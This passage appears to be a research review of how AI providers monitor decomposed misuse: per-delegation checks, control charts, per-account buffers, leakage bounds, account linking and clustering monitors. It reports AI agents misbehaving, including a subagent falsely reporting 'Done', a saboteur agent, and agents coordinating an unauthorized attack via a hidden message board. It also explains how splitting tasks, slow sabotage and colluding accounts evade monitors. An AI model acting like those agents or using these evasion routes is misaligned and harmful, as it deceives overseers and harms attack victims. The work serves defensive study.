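ControlValve checks each delegation against the original task. Its rules on instructions roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but they also stopped many legitimate tasks, because a step that becomes necessary partway through looks like a departure from the request. A misuse monitor that compared delegations with the opening request would likely produce false positives for the same reason. Kaer allowed fewer successful attacks and stopped fewer legitimate tasks, but it still completed far fewer ordinary trials than the unprotected system. Its planner often lacked details that a subagent had discovered but couldn't report.

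Kaer also accepted any subagent's report of success without checking the result, so a subagent that did no work and reported "Done" went undetected in 34% of trials. Magentic-One reads every reply, and this attack never worked against it. Mallick and colleagues then had a language model compare each output with its instruction. In trials where the malicious subagent always reported success, the share of attacks blocked rose from 87% to 97%, and the system completed about as many ordinary trials as before.

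None of these checks would stop the relief fund. The user writes the task policy, and a plan that needs web search, file writing and email would meet all four of Kaer's conditions. Comparing each delegation with the original task wouldn't help, since the orchestrator is doing what the user asked. The check on outputs would confirm that the donation page matches its instruction. All these checks are designed to detect departures from the user's wishes, so they miss misuse in which those wishes are themselves harmful. A misuse monitor could run at the same points, but it would have to judge whether the pieces add up to something harmful, and somebody other than the user would have to set its policy.

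For that purpose, the plan is the earliest place to look, because it can show every fragment before any of them runs. But AOrchestra has no such plan, because its orchestrator decides on one delegation at a time. If a plan does exist but changes, it needs checking again after each revision. In the relief fund case, even a complete plan might include only the instruction "add the registration number", without identifying whose number it is.

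The combined results provide the most evidence, but waiting for them takes time. Waiting makes sense when the finished product is dangerous, such as a harmful document assembled from harmless parts, because the provider can still withhold the final answer. It doesn't make sense when a subagent has already caused the harm, for example by sending emails.

If a provider can run only one kind of check, the best choice is probably one that runs at each delegation and reads all the delegations and results so far. This amounts to a sequential monitor on the orchestrator's session. It works whether or not there is a plan, and it could catch the relief fund at session 1.2.

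### Statistical monitoring of a whole group

Another approach is to monitor the group of agents as a single process and look for changes in its behavior, without judging individual requests. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) does this with control charts, a tool from factory quality control that plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range.

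Their measurement comes from putting the same questions to every agent at regular intervals. They turn the answers into embeddings, calculate how far the answers differ between agents and between times, and reduce those distances to one number $S_t$ for the whole group at time $t$. The alarm sounds when

$$|S_t - \hat{\mu}_t| > k\,\hat{\sigma}_t$$

where $\hat{\mu}_t$ and $\hat{\sigma}_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over a reference period, and a larger $k$ makes the chart less sensitive. A fixed chart always uses the same early period as its reference. An adaptive chart uses the most recent $w$ readings.

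Helm and colleagues simulated five GPT-4o mini agents that learned by asking each other questions. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. As the agents learned the new answers, the fixed chart raised repeated false alarms, while the adaptive chart, with $w = 200$, raised few.

One agent then became a saboteur, answering the others with a meaningless phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when the saboteur reached that rate within 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the readings mostly stayed within the normal range, even though the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level. The experiment also included 100 simulations of each condition with a simple program in place of the language model. At $k = 5$, slow sabotage was nearly indistinguishable from no sabotage.

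An adaptive chart misses slow change because its reference moves too. If the measurement rises steadily by an amount $D$ over 800 steps, the average of the last 200 readings lags about 100 steps behind, so the latest reading is only about $D/8$ above it. A sudden jump of $D$ would at first put the reading a full $D$ above the average. Helm and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how sabotage affects the measurement, that enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift the group by a set amount while the alarm rate stays close to normal. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that every monitor has to trade off false alarms about honest learning against missed slow sabotage.

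The method looks like a poor fit for decomposed misuse. It requires agents that last long enough to answer the same questions repeatedly, but a subagent may exist for only one subtask. The subagents in the relief fund also behave normally from start to finish, so there is no change to detect. When the chart does raise an alarm, it doesn't identify the agent responsible. The method might be more useful for noticing that somebody has taken over a long-running group of agents, although Helm and colleagues did not test that.

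### When the tree is missing

Agents can also communicate outside the recorded delegations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A call tree would have shown these agents as unrelated sessions. The agents were taking a test and no user had asked for the attack, so this was not user misuse.

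Someone misusing the model can remove the tree more simply by running the orchestrator privately. The provider then receives only the subagents' calls, and the user's software can omit or invent their parent identifiers.

Cryptographic signatures can make such records trustworthy when the participants have to use them. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that have no orchestrator. Each agent does part of a task and passes the original request, the work so far and the remaining work to the next agent. The paper's protocol produces a verifiable record of every step, from which an auditing program can rebuild the chain. The program detected 98% of attacks and identified the right agent. However, the attacks came from malicious agents inside the system, and the user was honest. A signature can prove who sent a message,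 but a dishonest user could still submit related requests as separate tasks.

If the relief fund's organizer ran the orchestrator privately, the provider would receive four sessions without a root. The registration number would still appear in two of them, but a monitor would first have to find those two among everybody else's traffic.

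## Tracking accounts and linking those that act together

If the organizer of the false relief fund sends all four sessions from one account, the provider can find them without a call tree because every request arrives under an account name. In per-account monitoring, the provider records what an account has asked and what the model answered, judges that record as a whole, and acts on the account if the record looks harmful.

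### What a per-account buffer keeps

An account may send thousands of requests, and rereading all of them whenever a new one arrives would cost too much. The provider therefore keeps a selection, called a buffer. The simplest kind is a rolling window of the most recent requests, but enough ordinary requests between the fragments will push the earlier fragments out of it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a buffer designed to avoid this. (Their paper predates the work on distributed agent attacks by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues.) It works in four steps:

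1. A classifier scores each new request for how harmful it looks on its own.
2. The software keeps the account's highest-scoring requests, up to 30 of them.
3. A language model reads these requests, ordered from most to least harmful, and labels the account harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses everything the account asks from then on.

Suppose an account has sent 400 requests, and eight of them, evenly spaced, are fragments of a campaign. A rolling window of 30 requests would contain 0.6 fragments on average. A buffer that keeps the 30 requests that look most harmful would hold all eight if each fragment scored higher than 95% of the account's ordinary requests, because only about 20 ordinary requests would score higher than the fragments. But if the fragments score no higher than ordinary requests, the buffer is a random sample and does no better than the window.

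The relief fund is a hard case for this reason. Looking up a charity's registration number may be the least suspicious request an account makes all week. If the account has sent only four requests, the lookup stays in the buffer. In a busy account, the software would probably discard it, and the donation page would then look ordinary.

Other campaigns are easier to spot when the provider looks at the whole account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each stage, including for cover letters and interview questions. Real job seekers make the same requests. An account that makes them under thirty different names is more suspicious, although it might belong to a careers adviser.

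The buffer is fairly cheap to run. It needs one extra model call per request, and because its contents seldom change, the monitor can reuse much of its earlier computation. The researchers assumed a monitor that could read about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 30 requests of 1,000 tokens each. Models can now read far more, so a rolling window could cover a much longer history, but the provider would pay more for the extra reading.

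### A test in which splitting the task helps

To test the buffer, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed questions that an attacker would have a reason to split. Most existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so an attacker would not need to disguise them. On other tests, a weak model without safeguards could do most of the work alone.

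The attacker in their scenario has two models. One is a weak model that answers anything and runs on the attacker's own computer, and the other is a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model writes the fragments, sends them to the strong model and combines the answers. For a set of tasks $T$, the misuse uplift is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone.

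They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and kept only those that passed three filters:

- DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer, which suggests that the question has one.
- Claude Sonnet refused the question.
- The weak models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, answered wrongly in at least four runs out of five.

Fifty biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. The exact share is unclear because the main text gives 4,800 candidates and an appendix gives 7,500. The questions seem to require knowledge of biology, since models' scores on them correlated closely with their scores on other hard biology tests. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions, but uplift was smaller on these, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

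A later revision of the paper added GPT-5, which answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 45.3% when Qwen2.5 7B split them into fragments. Training the Qwen model to write better fragments raised the figure to 50.6%. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering a forbidden question outright, reached at most 18.7%. Jailbreaks did better than splitting on models that refused less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

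The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% greatly overstates the uplift from GPT-5, which scored so low at first because it refused nearly everything. The weak model alone scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing at random among four options, so GPT-5's help added roughly 20 percentage points.

Uplift also depends on how capable the weak model already is. Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3 235B scored 73% either way, so an attacker with Qwen3 235B would not have improved their score by splitting these questions. Because freely available models keep improving, a benchmark of this kind soon needs harder questions.

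The fragments were also less innocent than the definition of decomposed misuse requires, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them. A provider could notice an account with that many refusals even without a buffer.

The multiple-choice format is another reason for caution. A little knowledge can eliminate wrong options, and choosing the right one doesn't show the ability to carry out a dangerous task. The benchmark also treats the answer that three models agree on as correct, so if all three make the same mistake, an attack that produces the right answer loses a point. With only 50 questions, each one is worth two percentage points.

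### How much the buffer improved detection

For the detection tests, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues counted fragments of the 50 refused questions as harmful and fragments of ordinary WMDP questions as harmless. This is a demanding test because both sets of questions concern hazardous subjects. It is closer to distinguishing an attacker from a biosecurity student than from a member of the general public.

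| Monitor | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| The same trained model | The account's buffer | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The account's buffer | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more from the buffer, presumably because it was better at working out what 30 requests had in common. Split misuse was still harder to detect than jailbreaks, for which the trained version of Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.89 on single prompts.

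The researchers also measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, at thresholds that catch 90% of harmful cases. When one request in 100 was harmful, precision was 1.5% for the monitor that judges single requests and 13% for the buffer. When one in 4,000 was harmful, precision was close to zero for the single-request monitor and 17% for the buffer. The entries in the paper's "FPR" column are always one minus the precision, so they give the share of flags that were wrong (81 to 87% for the buffer at these thresholds), not the false positive rate in the usual sense.

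These figures seem to make the buffer look better than it is. Apparently, the single-request monitor has to find harmful requests, which become rarer as the attacker adds harmless ones, while the buffer has to find harmful accounts, whose share needn't change. The simulated accounts had 10 to 400 requests each. If accounts were still this size when one request in 4,000 was harmful, at least 90% of the supposedly harmful accounts contained no harmful request, and no monitor could have recognized them. Yet the buffer's precision was about as high as when one request in ten was harmful. A monitor that flagged accounts at random would show the same steady precision, equal to the share of harmful accounts in the test.

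The AUC results are better evidence that the buffer helps. Even so, mixing in harmless requests caused many more false alarms with every classifier the researchers tried. The simulation also seems to fill each harmful account with fragments drawn at random from many forbidden questions, so a monitor could do well by identifying accounts with frequent questions about dangerous subjects, without detecting that several fragments belong to one task.

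### Limiting what each account can learn

A provider could instead try to limit how much dangerous knowledge each account obtains, whatever its purpose seems to be. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, offer a way to measure this. Let $q$ be a forbidden question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $h$ everything the attacker has learned from the model. The impermissible information leakage is

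$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log\frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}$$

where $p(a^* \mid q)$ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and $p(a^* \mid h, q)$ the confidence afterwards. The logarithm measures how many times over the confidence has grown. The factor in front of it reduces the score if the attacker is still unsure at the end. For example, a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms they leak 1.98 and 0.02 respectively.

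In experiments by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, a small model asked a larger one up to six questions related to a WMDP question that safety filters would have blocked. This extracted more information on average than a common jailbreak method and triggered fewer flags. The 2024 preprint of their paper reports between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack, depending on the attacking model and the subject. At the lower rate, a provider that bans accounts after their first flag would ban about one attacker in 33.

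Their main theorem about adding up answers concerns a safeguard that can't remember earlier conversations. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any single answer can leak on average. The expected leakage from $k$ answers, $L_k$, then satisfies

$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how much answer $j$ depends on the answers before it, given what the attacker believed at the start. The proof adds the answers one at a time. Total leakage is what the first answer leaks, plus what the second adds for somebody who already has the first, and so on. Each addition is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the dependence term. If the answers don't depend on one another in this sense, the extra terms vanish and the limit is $k\varepsilon$. This is only an upper bound, and answers that repeat each other will usually leak less.

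The theorem's bound covers all the answers an attacker receives, no matter which account receives them, so cooperating accounts can get around a per-account limit. On a question with four options, going from a 25% guess to certainty leaks $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Suppose the provider guarantees that no account will gain more than 0.2, which is about the leakage when confidence rises from 25% to 41%. If seven accounts pool independent answers, the bound on their total is 1.4, so the guarantee no longer rules out certainty. A monitor that checks accounts one by one would miss this because each account stays within its limit.

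The same problem arises in data privacy. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) considers systems that answer questions from a store of private documents and add random noise to protect them. Each account has a privacy budget, but cooperating accounts can each stay within budget while together using the combined total. They could also average their answers to cancel some of the noise, because the noise in each answer is independent.

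The provider could make the limit strict enough to allow for cooperation, but legitimate users would pay for it. One defense that Glukhov and colleagues describe returns the real answer with probability

$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{leakage from the worst possible answer}}$$

and otherwise returns nothing useful. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 and the provider wants the total to stay below 1. For a single account with six answers, $t$ is 1/6. For ten cooperating accounts with six answers each, it is 1/60, and an innocent person asking about the same subject would get a real answer one time in 60. They also prove a more general limit, under which a harmless user can learn a lot only if what that user wants to know is different from the forbidden knowledge. A vaccine researcher might often fail that condition.

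No provider could calculate this leakage for live accounts, because it would have to list every forbidden question and know what each attacker already believed. The measure is more practical in tests, where researchers know the correct answer and can read the attacking model's confidence directly.

### Which signals connect accounts

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid their buffer by using several accounts, but they argue that each new account takes effort to set up, since it may need its own payment method, for instance, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They also cite Anthropic's bans in the espionage campaign of September 2025 as evidence that acting on accounts is feasible. But the case gives less support to keeping a separate buffer for each account, because the attackers used so many accounts that any one buffer might have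 contained only a small part of an intrusion.

Providers therefore look for accounts that the same people control. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes several of the signals the company uses. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce.

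| Signal | What Anthropic reported | How innocent accounts could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | One company pays for all its staff |
| Network | IP addresses, which identify internet connections, helped to attribute the campaigns | Everyone at a university uses the same connection |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic | Many programs run on the hour |
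| Prompt similarity | Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts | A popular tool sends the same instructions for every customer |
| Other request data | Details sent with the requests matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Colleagues use the same software and settings |

Timing can also show how a group reacts to events. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans, which is more specific evidence.

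The outside evidence for these attributions is limited. Anthropic said it had high confidence in them and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions to collect outputs. This partly supports Anthropic's attributions, but both companies compete with DeepSeek. Anthropic also didn't say how often its methods link unrelated accounts.

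### Why copying a model is easier to notice

A company copying a model wants as many good answers as it can get, and each is useful by itself, so if the provider blocks half of them, the company can still use the rest. Decomposed misuse may need only a handful of answers, and blocking one can ruin the whole task. The relief fund, for example, needed four sessions, each with a different request.

This difference affects which signals a monitor can use. High volume and repetition exposed the copying campaigns, and Anthropic lists both among the hallmarks of such attacks. Research on detecting this kind of pattern began before chatbots became popular. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mention PRADA, a 2018 system that detected model theft by measuring whether the differences between successive queries looked unusual. But a small misuse campaign may contain no repeated prompts. Shared payment, network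 and timing should transfer better to such campaigns, because they depend much more on how somebody operates the accounts than on what the accounts ask for.

The distillation campaigns also suggest that bans alone achieve little against a well-funded opponent. The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers with large networks of accounts, and a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned. An attacker who makes only a few requests might not even need a replacement, since they could finish before the first ban.

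### Linking people who don't know each other

One shared signal is usually weak evidence that two accounts are working together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one pair of accounts in a million belongs to a joint attack, and that half of all attacking pairs share a network address, compared with one in 10,000 of the other pairs. A shared address then makes a joint attack about 5,000 times as likely, but the probability is still only about 0.5%.

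Two accounts may also share a payment card, as 20% of attacking pairs do but only one in a million other pairs. This signal isn't independent of a shared network, because people who share an office network often share an employer, and the employer often pays for their accounts. If one in 20 of the innocent pairs on the same network also shares a card, the probability that a pair with both signals is attacking is only about 2%. A monitor that treated the signals as independent would calculate 99.9%, even for two colleagues.

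Many people can also share a single account. A software company may serve thousands of customers through one account, and a buffer would then collect the most alarming requests from all of them. The language model that reviews the buffer could misclassify odd requests from 30 unrelated people as one person's plan. Anthropic found that a reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts had deliberately mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may not have known what else the network was doing.

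Suppose two students at the same university use the same writing tool. One looks up a charity's registration number before making a donation, and the other writes a donation page for a sports club. The provider links their accounts because they share a network and a tool. Judged together, their requests look much like the first half of the relief fund fraud, and a ban would punish both students for a fraud neither has considered.

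A provider can reduce this risk by treating a link between accounts as a reason to look more closely. It could require a second, unrelated signal before pooling two buffers, or ask the account holders to verify their identities before refusing their requests. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it described as the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest users of those routes also often share networks, tools and funding sources, so a linking system is especially likely to group them by mistake unless a verified-access program has already established who they are.

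## Clustering live traffic to find related fragments

If the accounts in a campaign share no payment card, network or timing pattern, the provider can still compare their requests. Fragments of one campaign often concern the same target, such as one company's server, and may resemble each other even when each looks harmless. In their 2026 work on distributed agent attacks, Brown and colleagues used this idea to build a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together.

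The grouping has to happen while the user waits for a reply, because a batch that runs overnight can't stop an intrusion that takes an hour. A provider could also group its stored traffic in periodic batches, as Anthropic's Clio system does, which would allow more thorough grouping.

### The test attack

To create campaigns for the monitor to find, Brown and colleagues adapted ARTEMIS, an existing multi-agent program for security testing. Its orchestrator describes each part of the task to a subagent as ordinary engineering work. Each subagent has a fresh context, which represents a session in a different user account. The subagents' results go into a database so the orchestrator can combine them, and a separate tool periodically checks whether the task is complete.

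The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises in which the solver has to find a secret piece of text, usually by exploiting a weakness that the organizers planted. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the subagents were copies of the stronger GPT-5.2. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard exercises. With ten subagents, it solved 36.7% when it disguised the fragments and 40.0% when it didn't. That difference is smaller than one exercise, so the disguise seems to have barely reduced the attacker's success. Allowing 20 subagents instead of ten lowered the rate to 20%.

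These gains depend on the orchestrator being weak. GLM-5, a more capable model, solved 90% of the same exercises both alone and through disguised subagents. An attacker who already has GLM-5 would gain nothing on these exercises by sending fragments to GPT-5.2.

Brown and colleagues tested a stateless monitor, in which GPT-4.1 mini read one context at a time and decided whether the agent was working on a cybersecurity task or an ordinary software task. At what they call modest false positive rates, it caught nearly every campaign that kept its fragments in one session, but only about 20% of the distributed ones. The distributed campaigns could also take more than twice as many actions before the first flag. On average, the monitor caught single-session campaigns while they were still gaining access, but distributed campaigns had carried out almost the whole exploit by the time it flagged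 them.

Concealing an attack by distributing it may still make it less successful. When gpt-oss-120b kept the work in one session and chose each request after seeing the previous answer, it solved 63.9% of a slightly different set of 12 exercises. GPT-5.2 by itself solved 44.4% of that set. The distributed attack's rate was also well below 63.9%, although the two sets differ too much for an exact comparison.

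### How the monitor groups requests

Let $x_t$ be a new request together with the context of its session so far. The monitor handles it in six steps:

1. A stateless monitor gives $x_t$ a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns $x_t$ into an embedding $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that related texts lie close together.
3. The software compares $e_t$ with the centroid of every existing cluster and finds the nearest. A cluster is a group of similar contexts, and its centroid is roughly their average embedding.
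4. If even the nearest centroid is too far away, the software opens a new cluster at $e_t$. Otherwise $x_t$ joins the nearest cluster, and the centroid shifts slightly to take account of it.
5. The software stores $x_t$ and its score in the cluster's buffer, unless an identical copy is already there.
6. If $s_t$ is high, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from different sessions, a second language model reviews $x_t$ alongside the most suspicious stored contexts and allows or refuses it. All other requests go ahead without review.

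To measure closeness, the software takes the inner product of $e_t$ with each centroid, which means that it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The inner product is larger when two embeddings point in similar directions. If the $M_t$ existing clusters have centroids $c_1, \ldots, c_{M_t}$, the third step picks

$$j^* = \arg\max_{j}\, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

The brackets stand for the inner product, and $j^*$ is the index of the nearest cluster. The software opens a new cluster if the largest inner product is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{route}}$.

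The similarity threshold is difficult to set because small differences in wording can scatter one campaign over many clusters if it is too high, while a low threshold may put everyone who writes Python in the same cluster. Brown and colleagues tuned the threshold by experiment, along with a rule that merges two clusters when new contexts keep matching both.

Online clustering, which groups items as they arrive without storing and comparing them all, is much older than language model agents. The methods that Brown and colleagues cite include DBSTREAM and DenStream. *COMPASS* (2023), which uses online clustering to recognize human activities from smartphone sensors, explains that DBSTREAM adds a new item to a small cluster only if it falls within a fixed radius of the cluster's center, and later merges clusters that overlap enough. *DenDrift* (2021) explains that DenStream gradually reduces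 the weight of clusters that don't change and eventually treats the lightest ones as noise.

Both of these methods can discard old items, which limits memory use. For a misuse monitor, this also removes outdated suspicions about innocent users, but it could delete the first fragments of a slow campaign before the last ones arrive. The misuse monitor's published steps don't include a rule for discarding old items.

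### How moderate scores add up to a review

The monitor adds up the $k$ highest scores in a cluster's buffer. If $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest and so on, accumulated evidence triggers a review when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} > \theta_{\text{sum}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{(k)} > \theta_{\min}$$

The second condition requires at least $k$ stored contexts to be somewhat suspicious, because two alarming requests and two trivial ones could have the same total as four moderately suspicious requests.

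Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k = 4$, $\theta_{\text{sum}} = 1.8$ and $\theta_{\min} = 0.3$, and that a request triggers a review by itself at a score of 0.8. Four accounts ask about the same company's systems.

| Account | Request | Score | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | List the machines on the network | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | Check whether some passwords still work | 0.55 | 0.95 |
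| C | Find which database tables hold login details | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| D | Copy a folder to an outside server | 0.45 | 1.90 |

None of the scores is near 0.8, so a monitor that judged each request alone would allow all four. The total passes 1.8 when account D's request arrives, and the reviewing model then receives all four requests together. If it classifies them as an intrusion, it refuses the copying request.

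The refusal comes after three completed fragments and applies only to the request from account D. The algorithm has no step that cuts off accounts A, B and C. A provider that wanted to stop the campaign would have to add one, and would then need more confidence that the accounts are linked.

Adding up only the highest scores keeps harmless requests from diluting the evidence. If the same cluster also held 200 harmless requests with scores of 0.05 each, the average score would be 0.058, too low to suggest an attack, but the top four scores would still add up to 1.90.

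The relief fund fraud would probably get past this monitor. Its four sessions look so ordinary that their scores might all be close to zero, and four scores of 0.05 add up to only 0.2. The sessions might also fall into different clusters, because looking up a charity's registration number and sending emails to a list of addresses are different kinds of work. The method needs fragments that are each slightly suspicious and similar to one another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it helps when the fragments leave "repeated, semantically related evidence".

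### Why repeated requests need special treatment

Copies of the same request can push a buffer's total over the threshold when an innocent user's program keeps retrying, or they can take up space needed for other fragments. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the second problem in a different kind of monitor, one that tracks a single user across sessions.

Isak and Dressman's test included a detector based on *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions. The detector keeps only the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and has a language model judge them. They took 100 attacks and repeated the messages from one session of each attack up to 25 times. With up to 15 repetitions, the detector caught between 59% and 71% of the attacks. It caught 44% with 20 repetitions and 43% with 25. The earlier results vary by 12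 points without any pattern, so part of the fall could be chance. But the fall came when copies of one message could fill all 20 places, so a plausible explanation is that the copies crowded out other messages.

Isak and Dressman's own monitor, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that an attack requires, and a language model marks which ones the user has already obtained. Repeated components don't change the checklist, and Magnet caught between 62% and 73% of attacks at every level of repetition. In a broader test on 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, the 20-message detector 72.0% and Magnet 75.0%. These results also support joining sessions in general, but Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker uses only one account. A provider might be able to keep a checklist for each cluster instead of each user, if experts had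 already listed the attack's components.

Brown and colleagues remove repeats by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Changing a single word changes the hash, so reworded copies remain in the buffer. This may matter less in a live monitor than in the 20-message detector, because many suspicious variants raise the total and trigger the review sooner. The reviewing model could still miss the less suspicious fragments if the variants take up all the space.

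### The model that reads across accounts

The reviewing model, which Brown and colleagues call the cross-context monitor, receives a summary of the cluster and a list of stored contexts, the most suspicious first. Each entry has a score, a session identifier and a shortened transcript. The model returns a harmfulness score and a decision to allow or deny the new request.

The model's instructions tell it to first determine whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Attack steps repeated across sessions count as strong evidence of systematic misuse, more so than repetition within one session. The model should not refuse merely because people mention vulnerabilities or security exercises. It may refuse if the sessions together form a coherent attack, or if one request contains a concrete harmful step in an already suspicious trajectory. The instructions describe the individual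 scores as hints rather than proof, and warn that the transcripts may contain text meant to mislead the model.

These rules make sense for an attack spread across many accounts, but the entries identify only sessions, not accounts. A security consultant who opens five sessions for one job could look like five sources that confirm each other. A provider could reduce this error by adding account details to each entry, but it would then need a separate rule for attackers who open many sessions under one account.

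Shortening the transcripts lets the model compare more sessions at once, but the software may cut the detail that connects two of them. For example, a password might appear at the end of one long session and at the start of another.

### Why each request stays cheap

Let $d$ be the number of values in an embedding and $N_t$ the number of contexts already seen. Grouping all of them again for each request would take on the order of $dN_t^2$ operations, because the software would compare every context with every other. Searching all the old contexts for the ones most similar to the new request takes about $dN_t$. Brown and colleagues compare the new request only with the $M_t$ centroids, which brings the cost of each request down to

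$$O(1) + O(M_t d) + O(M_t \log M_t) + q_t C_{\text{review}}$$

The first term covers computing the stateless monitor's score, which takes the same amount of work regardless of how much traffic came before. The second covers comparing the embedding with the centroids, and the third covers sorting the results. In the last term, $C_{\text{review}}$ is the cost of a review, and $q_t$ is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

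With embeddings of 1,000 numbers, a million earlier contexts and 10,000 clusters, regrouping everything would require about a million billion operations. Searching every context would require about a billion, and comparing against the centroids about ten million. Sorting 10,000 results adds about 130,000 more.

The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than contexts. If every user did something unique, the number of clusters would grow almost as fast as the traffic. In the experiments, the monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters. The formula's first term stands for a language model reading the whole context, which probably takes longer than ten million simple operations on modern hardware, so this step may be the slow one even though the term looks negligible.

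In the simulation, the extra work added little delay beyond that of the stateless monitor for about 99% of requests. Nearly all the added delay fell on the few requests that went to review.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed the distributed attacks at random into published records of coding agents and web assistants at work, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations. Both systems used GPT-4.1 mini for all judging, so the stateful monitor did not benefit from a better model.

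One refused harmful request is enough for a campaign to count as caught in the table.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
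| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where both monitors caught 85% of campaigns but the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. In a test with 27,200 harmless conversations, that would be about 1,170 instead of 2,450. A real provider would still find 1,170 far too many, and misuse is probably much rarer in its traffic than one conversation in a hundred.

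The stateless monitor did much better here than in the first experiment, where it caught about 20% of distributed attacks, even though the same model did the judging both times. A different false positive rate may explain the gap, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The 20% figure therefore isn't a suitable baseline for the stateful monitor's results. In the direct comparison, clustering raised recall by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points.

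With only 50 attack tasks, a gain of 11 points is between five and six campaigns. The repeated runs changed the harmless traffic but not the attacks, so they provide little evidence of how the monitor would handle a new set of attacks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from clustering. The stateful monitor sends requests with high scores to a second model, which can override the score and so prevent a false positive. The second model might help even if it were given only the current request, but Brown and colleagues don't report testing that version.

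The paper's claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks 30% earlier is based on the monitor's more sensitive setting, which interrupts 4.30% of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the stateless one. At those settings, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the stateless one caught 68.3%. The paper doesn't report the stateless monitor's false positive rate at that point. Based on its other results, the rate was somewhere between 1.47% and 9.01%, so the stateless monitor may have interrupted fewer harmless conversations than the stateful one, in which case the stateful monitor detected attacks earlier partly because its setting was stricter.

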